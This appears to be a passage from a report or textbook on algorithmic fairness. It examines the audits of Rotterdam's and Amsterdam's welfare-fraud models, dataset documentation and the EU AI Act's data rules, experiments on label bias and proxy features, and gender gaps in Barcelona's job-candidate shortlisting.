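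Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) had criticised the model before the journalists obtained it. Its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* warned that low literacy could act as a proxy feature and produce biased results. Nobody could trace how the developers had settled ethical questions, and recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the court's recommendations and suspended the model that year. It later told the journalists that it had changed the features four times but could not remove the bias. The code also contained a script for testing whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

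### Changing one attribute at a time

The journalists had the model and the records, so they could test how a person's score would change if one attribute were different. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and ran both through the model. They counted a score as high-risk if it fell within the range of the top 10% of scores in the original data.

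Some features had to change together. For example, a person with two children must also be a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and the data. They also combined several attributes into profiles resembling the people they had interviewed.

| Profile | Compared with | How much more often the score was high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Strong Dutch | 2.2 times |
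| Has not passed the Dutch-language requirement | Passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with financial difficulties | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

These results can differ from a direct comparison of real people. Parents made up 1.7 times as large a share of the high-risk group as of the whole dataset. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of high scores was only 1.09 times the normal share, so most of the excess came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. Real women scored 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing only the sex widened the gap to almost 0.02. Women's other characteristics, perhaps including better Dutch, had partly offset the penalty.

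The test is strong evidence about how this model calculated its scores, but it can't show that the scores were wrong. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on their forms, an accurate model would also give them higher scores, though one may still object to investigating them for it. To check whether the scores were accurate, the journalists would have needed the labels, preferably for people whom the city had investigated at random. Some of the invented people were also improbable, such as a person over 60 with a small child, so their scores are weak evidence of how the model treats real recipients.

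The test can also miss discrimination because it holds everything else constant. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a caseworker's comment in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comment raised the score slightly. Changing only the language features leaves out that effect. The test also shows no effect when the attribute is not a feature, as with test applications to a lender that ignores race. Amsterdam's model did not use nationality, but it wrongly flagged some nationalities far more often than others.

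### What high scores picked up

In 2017, Rotterdam tested the model on people it had not yet investigated for the project. Investigators checked 151 people drawn from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 drawn at random, without knowing which group each person was in. They reclaimed or ended benefits for 40.4% of the first group and 30.7% of the second. A difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The difference was clearer for ended benefits alone (22.5% against 8.9%), and the city concluded that the model worked.

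Two findings in the same report should have worried the team more. All 151 high scorers had been investigated before, compared with 30.6% of the random group, and for 88% of the high scorers an earlier investigation had apparently found nothing. High scorers were also more likely to leave welfare for work or study before anyone could investigate them (8% against 3%). The team recognised that the model might be predicting success as well as illegality, and that the city ought to encourage these people.

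A later internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Both descriptions can fit a weak model, and a recipient cannot learn from either whether the errors were evenly distributed.

### How investigations become training data

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so each year's investigations could affect the next year's scores. Braun and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a hypothetical example in which women mostly enter the records through tips, men mostly enter through neighbourhood campaigns, and tips are better at uncovering errors. With made-up numbers, 50 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men in the records have a "yes" label. A model trained on these records would score women as riskier, even if errors were equally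 common among all the women and men on welfare.

If the city then checks another 200 women because of their scores and finds errors in 40, the figure for women falls to 90 out of 300, or 30%. The overestimate of women's risk shrinks because their high scores lead the city to keep checking them. A group whose scores are wrongly low gets few checks, so the city collects little data that could correct the mistake. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the courts and hospitals, except that here the model's scores help determine who supplies the next labels.

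Repeated checks can also make a person look riskier. If someone had been investigated several times, an early version of Rotterdam's dataset used the first investigation that found something. Suppose every check has a 10% chance of finding an error. Someone checked three times has a 27% chance of a "yes" label, compared with 10% for someone equally careful with their forms who was checked once. If the model then sends investigators back to people who have been checked many times, this difference will grow.

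Random checks would limit the damage from training on past investigations. Rotterdam carried some out, but it combined their results with those from campaigns and from the model. A committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit recommended combining profiling with random samples and selection by experts (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). It would allow profiling under strict conditions, but not with features such as sex, postcode, literacy, number of children or a caseworker's view of someone's assertiveness. It considered age acceptable, which may be right in principle, but a model trained on data from only 52 people under 27 has little basis for predicting their risk.

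### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of them. Harry Bodaar, a former investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said the city had therefore "wrongly harassed people". Smart Check was supposed to do the first screening and send fewer people to investigators, but a higher proportion of those whose applications had real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

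The developers used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

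Amsterdam's training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Amsterdam had restricted the features far more carefully than Rotterdam, but its labels had a similar origin.

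The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The developers dropped age and reduced the number of features in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system.

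### Which errors should be equal?

The city obtained its first realistic results in May 2022. It ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later received the city's totals for each group and calculated several fairness measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
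|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that staff had judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others to be worth investigating. As in the lending example, such a gap generally prevents a model from equalising every measure. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

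All but the first of these measures rely on the staff's judgement of who deserved an investigation, so they would understate the bias if staff were too ready to suspect non-Dutch applicants.

By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western nationality. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without good reason.

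### Reweighting the past

The developers tried to correct the bias between Western and non-Western nationalities by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count more than others during training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not been, and less weight to the rest.

The table below applies a standard formula for such weights to invented data. Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and the label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Half of the 200 cases were worth investigating, so the expected number in each row is 50.

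| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number | With several addresses | With several addresses, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 | 8 | 10 |
| Western, not worth it | 60 | 0.83 | 50 | 12 | 10 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| Non-Western, not worth it | 40 | 1.25 | 50 | 32 | 40 |

The model uses applicants' number of addresses but not their nationality. In the raw data, 56% of people with several addresses were worth investigating, compared with 44% of people with one, so the model gives people with several addresses a higher score. As a result, 80% of non-Western applicants get the higher score, compared with 20% of Western applicants. In the weighted data, the share worth investigating is 50% regardless of the number of addresses, so the number no longer affects the model's score.

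After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate on the old applications. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Amsterdam stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The gap between men and women remained, however, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials about such effects, arguing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

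### The live pilot

In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| Original model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
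| Reweighted model, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Published accounts disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so this comparison may use figures from different periods.

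The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. A model trained on data in which more than half the cases are worth investigating will overestimate how common such cases are among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones. Suppose the reweighted model mostly flags people whose savings are unclear. If 10% of the honest applicants in each group had unclear savings in the old data, the model would have wrongly flagged both groups equally often. If the figures were 15% for Dutch and 8% for non-Dutch applicants the next year, the same model would wrongly flag honest Dutch applicants almost twice as often as honest non-Dutch ones. The developers had balanced the errors for one set of applicants, and the weights do not change when the applicants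 do. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave few errors to compare in each group.

Lighthouse Reports could not check the individual cases because privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, although the results were in the same direction.

### Why the city stopped, and whether it should have started

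Team members wanted about another year to improve the model, but de Koning conceded that they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

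One can read this as a success for auditing. Amsterdam tested its model before and during live use, disclosed it to journalists and stopped using it after a few months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for years and left a bias test in its code unused. Amsterdam's tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The Participation Council had objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and no bias test could settle that objection. The possible benefit also looks small, judging by the city's other figures. If caseworkers flagged 7% of people and were wrong about slightly more than half, a perfect model would have spared about four people in every hundred an unnecessary investigation. De Zwart thought that the city had used every tool that responsible-AI guidelines recommend, but that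 the project was "fundamentally a bad idea" because past data cannot justify suspicion of an individual. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. Black and colleagues' pipeline cards would have prompted the city to consider such alternatives in the first stage, before anyone trained a model.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that ending the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. He called that "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory too.

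The audit was useful because it stopped a model that did not work. But it could not settle whether the city should profile applicants at all, and a better result would not have answered the council's objection. Berkers's point weakens the case for simply returning to the old process, but it supports correcting the caseworkers' bias at least as much as building another model. Bodaar said "Niente, zero, nada" to using AI to evaluate applicants again.

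### Helping people instead of scoring them

Some critics wanted the cities to use their resources to help people rather than investigate them. After the Court of Audit's report, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged Rotterdam's council to stop profiling welfare recipients and help them with their paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. El Aazani and colleagues' committee would allow more features if the purpose were to help people, since a mistaken offer of help does much less harm than a mistaken investigation.

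In its *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024), Gemeente Rotterdam told the city council that 89% of the checks in 2023 had found the benefit lawful. The city planned to send recipients a plain-language flyer before each check, have staff help with the forms and ask people afterwards how the check had gone. These changes may not be enough to win support for another algorithm. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. In October 2025, the city proposed revised rules for its algorithms, citing the Court of Audit's advice and the EU's AI Act among its reasons (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

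## Datasheets, provenance records and the data rules of the EU AI Act

Many single men were in Rotterdam's records only because the city had run a campaign against men who lived alone. A data scientist who received the finished table could not have known that. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators record such facts and pass them on with the data. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing its behavior, test results and recommended uses.

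The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset. Creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and then answer each group at the relevant stage. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because the questions are meant to make creators think about what they are doing. The answers are also meant to help later users decide whether the data suit their task.

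### A datasheet for Adult

Researchers often test fairness methods on Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census database. The table applies one or two datasheet questions from each group to Adult. The figures come from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*.

| Group of questions | Example | Answer for Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | What task did the creators have in mind? | Predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
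| Composition | Which groups does the dataset identify, and how large are they? | 68% are men and 32% women; 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 |
| Collection process | Did someone observe the data, or did people report them? When? | People reported their own incomes, in the 1990s |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | The dataset shows which side of $50,000 a person is on, but not the income itself |
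| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | Any that need current incomes or records of real decisions |
| Distribution | How can others get it? | From the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository |
| Maintenance | Will anyone update it? | The records still describe the 1990s |

Men outnumber women by two to one in the dataset, although about half of American adults are women, so a good datasheet would have to explain who is missing. The $50,000 threshold, in 1994 dollars, is more than $100,000 in today's prices. A lower threshold could have produced a different gap between men and women, but nobody can check this from the dataset alone because the incomes are missing.

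Answering the question about uses reveals a larger problem. The label in Adult records whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, which no bank or employer decides. Researchers treat a high income as the favourable outcome, much like getting a loan or a job, so the label is a proxy target for a decision that the dataset does not contain.

Data can be bad even when its datasheet is accurate. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, or that a variable measures what it should. For example, a hospital could correctly record next year's costs as the label without asking whether costs reflect illness. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) similarly objects that datasheets make data more transparent but give reviewers no systematic way to judge its quality.

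### What creators leave blank

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. It looked for about 40 pieces of information on each dataset's download page. Very few datasets had more than half.

Of the 100 datasets, 95 came with a description of tasks they had already been used for, but only 53 had pages explaining how the creators had obtained the data. Thirty-nine pages described sampling, cleaning or labelling, 19 gave the period of collection, and two named uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two included information on consent and none included an analysis of how the data might affect the people in them. An auditor looking for selective labels or label bias needs details such as sampling and labelling, which most of the pages left out.

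The repositories' own forms made a large difference to what was documented. All the pages at the UCI and OpenML repositories gave the terms of use, compared with 48% at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. All the Hugging Face pages had information about updates, and none at UCI or OpenML did. Repositories could probably get more information about how people labelled their data by adding a field for it.

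A form doesn't guarantee useful answers, however. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 of Hugging Face's "dataset cards" and found that 84% of their section titles matched ones the platform's community suggests. But *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that while 68% of cards had at least some of the recommended description, only 18% gave the source of the data, 17% covered how the dataset came about, and 9% covered what to consider before using it.

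Research papers document datasets more fully than download pages do. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) looked for 30 pieces of information in each of 602 papers that introduced datasets, and found 64% of the items on average. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or explained missing data. A language model read 500 of the papers without human review, so the averages are approximate. They also don't show that documentation has improved since the earlier studies, because a paper has more room than a download page and conferences often expect a section on limitations. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) still found dataset cards strong on technical detail but weak on privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations.

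NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires every dataset submitted in 2026 to come with a record of "Responsible AI" information, such as how the creators collected the data. The record uses Croissant, a machine-readable format that covers many of the same subjects as a datasheet. Arda and colleagues want language models to draft these records from papers, which would save time but skip the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted. The models also could not supply facts missing from the papers, and in the 102 papers that people checked, 28% of the answers were missing.

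There is some evidence that datasheets help people notice problems. In Boyd's (2020) *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, 23 engineers thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. Those who had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those who did not. The study was small, the participants knew someone was listening, and engineers who mention a problem may still not delay a product to fix it. When Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on company teams, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

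All of these counts cover public datasets, and nobody has published a comparable count for the private records that hospitals, lenders and cities use to train their models. Developers who use private records have less reason to document them for outsiders, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of this documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 10 sets the rules for data. They apply to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into use or on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider's practices must cover:

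- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
- how staff labelled, cleaned and combined them
- the assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent
- possible biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs, and measures to prevent or reduce them
- gaps in the data and ways to deal with them.

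The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must account for the place and setting where people will use the system.

The rule on assumptions comes closest to Obermeyer and colleagues' test of the target. It would have required the developer of the health-cost score to state the assumption that spending represents need. The rule on outputs and inputs matches the case of Rotterdam, which retrained its model each year on investigations that the model had helped to choose. But Article 10 does not prescribe a test for either problem. A provider could write down a false assumption about its label, and a regulator would need other data to show that it was false.

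The provider must describe its data in technical documentation, which the Act calls "datasheets". This documentation is for regulators, not the public. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, public bodies that enforce discrimination law can get the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for AI systems. That regulator must request it from the provider if necessary. A rejected loan applicant can't use this process and would have to persuade one of these bodies to examine the documentation.

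### Using protected attributes to look for bias

An auditor comparing groups has to know who belongs to each one. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an organisation that already holds data on sex or age can usually test for differences between those groups without special permission.

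The amended Act's new Article 4a allows a provider of a high-risk system to use special categories of personal data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must restrict and record who has access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

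The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it, on the same conditions, to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A city that bought a fraud model could therefore test it for ethnic bias itself, but the extension does not require anyone to do so. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that the practice remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported.

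The duty to delete data protects people from its misuse, but it could make later bias checks harder. Amsterdam's reweighted model treated nationalities almost equally when tested on old applications, then wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants in the live pilot. A provider who deleted ethnicity data after a successful first test would have to collect it again to detect a similar reversal.

### A later deadline, and standards that are late

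Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can look for bias before Article 10 requires them to.

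The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for postponing the rules. A provider who follows an official European standard can presume that it has met the corresponding legal requirement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement should give companies the standards before the rules take effect. The standards were still late when the EU adopted the amendment in July 2026. Article 10 itself sets no threshold for "sufficient" representativeness and no method for measuring bias, so providers preparing now have to choose their own.

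### Removing people and corrupting labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* provides evidence on which flaws a provider should look for first. The researchers damaged the training data from seven datasets in controlled ways and measured the effect on the models' decisions. In some runs, they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group. In others, they kept everyone but changed the same shares of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

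Their main measure compares how often the model recognises people who have a favourable label. With *a* for the advantaged group, *d* for the disadvantaged group, *y* for the label and *ŷ* for the model's decision:

gap = P(*ŷ* favourable | *y* favourable, *a*) − P(*ŷ* favourable | *y* favourable, *d*)

If a model recognises 80% of the men with high incomes and 60% of the women with high incomes, the gap is 0.20. For the medical images, a "favourable" label means the patient has the condition, since recognition can lead to treatment. The second column of the table gives the AUC with which the other features predict group membership, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

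| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Strength of proxies (AUC) | Gap with original data | Gap with the whole group removed | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime rates, communities not classed as white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
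| Employment, people not classed as white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German loans, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing people had surprisingly little effect. Removing 80% of a group never moved the average gap by more than 0.03. Removing everyone in the group made the gap significantly larger in only two cases, women in Adult and women in the X-ray data, and made it smaller for unmarried people in Adult. Changing labels had a far larger effect. In Adult, corrupting a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman.

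Under-representation probably mattered so little because the same features predicted the outcome in both groups. If education and working hours are associated with high incomes among both men and women, a model can learn the pattern from men and apply it to women. It would do worse where the pattern differs, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of a model that misses heart attacks in women. Seven datasets are too few to show how common such differences are. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that developers with few good records from a group should save them for testing, because too little test data can hide a problem.

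The test labels may already have contained errors. For COMPAS, they record rearrests, so they share the faults of arrest records. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to a dataset, not the total effect of the errors already in it.

### Why proxies make bad labels worse

The gap grew most where the features best predicted group membership. When the researchers changed every favourable label in the group, the four cases with an AUC above 0.9 ended with gaps of 0.48 to 0.67. In the two cases with an AUC below 0.7, the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

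The example of the invented lender can show why. Suppose it has 100 reliable borrowers in each of two groups, all with the same finances, and bookkeeping errors wrongly record a missed payment for 40 of those in group B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts a 20% risk for everyone, because 40 of the 200 borrowers have a recorded missed payment. This is below the lender's 25% cut-off, so the lender approves them all. If the model is also given a postcode that reveals the group, it predicts 0% for group A and 40% for group B, and the lender rejects every reliable borrower in group B.

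Without the postcode, the errors affect both groups, which keeps the gap small but does not make the predictions right. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender would have rejected all 200. Similarly, in the experiments, weak proxies sometimes led the model to recognise fewer people in the advantaged group as well.

If the lender had left group B out of the training data, the model would have predicted 0% for everyone and accepted them all. Adding people with biased labels can therefore hurt the group they belong to. The researchers tested this by changing 20% of the favourable labels and comparing models trained with and without the disadvantaged group. The average gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Only the difference for unmarried people in Adult was more than twice its standard deviation.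 The experiments show that adding people with biased labels does not reliably help, but provide only weak evidence that leaving them out is better.

The researchers also removed the features most closely related to the protected attribute, one at a time. The more they removed, the less the corrupted labels widened the gap.

These results are consistent with the wording of Article 10, which covers errors and assumptions as well as representativeness. But the article does not rank these three or mention proxies. Counting the members of each group is much easier than finding out whether their labels are right, so a provider in a hurry may count them and neglect to check the labels.

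### What a data bias profile records

To help developers find these problems, the researchers propose a *data bias profile* to accompany a dataset. It contains three numbers, all of which can be computed without outside data.

The first is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's, which is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 for men and women in the Adult dataset. Another is the strength of the proxies, measured as in the table above.

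The number for label bias is harder to calculate. The developer trains a model on part of the data, checks how well it ranks people in the rest, and calculates two differences. The first is how much better the model separates favourable from unfavourable labels in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. The second is the chance that the model ranks an advantaged person with a favourable label above a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable one, minus the chance that it ranks a disadvantaged person with a favourable label above an advantaged person with an unfavourable one. The profile records the average of the two differences. Random errors in one group's labels make those labels harder to predict, so a high number is a warning of possible label bias.

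When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, usually only the matching number changed much. The exception was COMPAS, where the number for label bias barely changed. The profile also correctly indicated where removing a proxy would help. For unmarried people in Adult, where the profile showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, removing the feature most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the unfairness. In the employment data, where both were weak, doing the same made almost no difference.

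The researchers acknowledge that the profile cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from wrong labels or a real difference. In the Adult dataset, 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. Unmarried people are younger on average, which would lower their incomes even if the records had no errors. The profile also lacks thresholds for how much bias is too much.

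The profile might also miss some real label bias. The researchers chose at random which labels to change, but real errors often follow a pattern. If the lender's late bookkeeping affects only certain branches and the branch is a feature, the model can predict the false records well. Both groups' labels would then look easy to predict, and the profile could give a low number for a serious error. The developer would still need customers' receipts, or some other measure of who paid.

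### When the training data are secret

Many organisations now build tools on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, but the suppliers of these models rarely disclose all the training data. This information is often missing even for models that anyone can download. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of components for about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and found that only 39% of the lists included any information about datasets.

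The AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system, the organisation that builds it, some leverage over its suppliers. Under the amended Article 25, the provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. An organisation that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to screen benefit claims, becomes the provider under the same article. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

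It is unclear how Article 10 applies to an employer that instructs a language model to score applicants but does no training itself. For high-risk systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the test data. The employer might argue that its system belongs in this category, but a regulator might reply that the system still depends on training, even if another company did it.

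Either way, an auditor can examine everything the organisation added. If the employer trained the model further on its own past hiring decisions, the auditor can ask who made them and whether they favoured one group. If the employer only wrote instructions for the model, those instructions define the target. "Rate how well this person would fit in" is prone to different biases from "check whether this person has the required licence". The auditor can change the instructions or withhold part of an application, then measure how each group's results change.

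The employer can also create test data and write a full datasheet for them. If it uses applications from people whose later work it has assessed carefully, it could draw Obermeyer and colleagues' chart to see whether people with the same score perform equally well in every group. The test data should be new, because a language model may have been trained on a public dataset such as Adult and could do well by reproducing memorized answers.

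If the chart shows a gap, the auditor can establish that changing an instruction narrows it, but not which training records caused it. They cannot count who was missing from the supplier's data, check its labels for mistakes or retrain the original model without those mistakes. The supplier could do all three, so the written agreement under Article 25 should specify whether the supplier must.

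## Barcelona's job-placement service and what an outcome-only audit missed

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The vendor keeps its matching method secret, so the agency is in a similar position to an employer that screens applicants with another company's language model. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through the agency's whole process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

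For full-time jobs, Barcelona's job-placement service shortlisted women at about three quarters of the rate for men. An audit that looked only at who got a job would have missed this, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Who decides, and what the agency records

Software does only part of the selection. An employer describes the job, and one of the agency's analysts turns the description into a search and picks a shortlist from the results.

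| Stage | Who decides | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receiving the vacancy | The employer | The job's sector, salary and hours, but no documented check of its requirements |
| 2. Assigning an analyst | The agency | Nothing that would let it compare one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. Choosing search terms | The analyst | No keywords |
| 4. Searching | The analyst sets the filters, and TalentClue matches and ranks | No filters, and nothing about how the platform ranks people |
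| 5. Returning profiles | TalentClue | The matching candidates, but not the people the search left out |
| 6. Shortlisting | The analyst | Who made the shortlist, but not why |
| 7. Hiring | The employer | Some hires, but no systematic record of employers' decisions |

The filters include sex and age. An analyst could exclude everyone over 50 from a search without leaving a trace.

### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

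The hiring figures imply that women were selected at about 0.93 times the rate of men ((49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) = 0.93). That is well above 0.80, the traditional threshold of American employment regulators (the "four-fifths rule"). Galdón-Clavell then looked at shortlisting, an earlier stage, and separated the vacancies by hours and salary.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
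|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

For full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women's entries and 11.87% of men's, a ratio of 0.758. Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for jobs that offer more money or security. The salary figures probably cover only some of the vacancies, because men's shortlisting rate in every salary band is below their overall rate of 11.89%.

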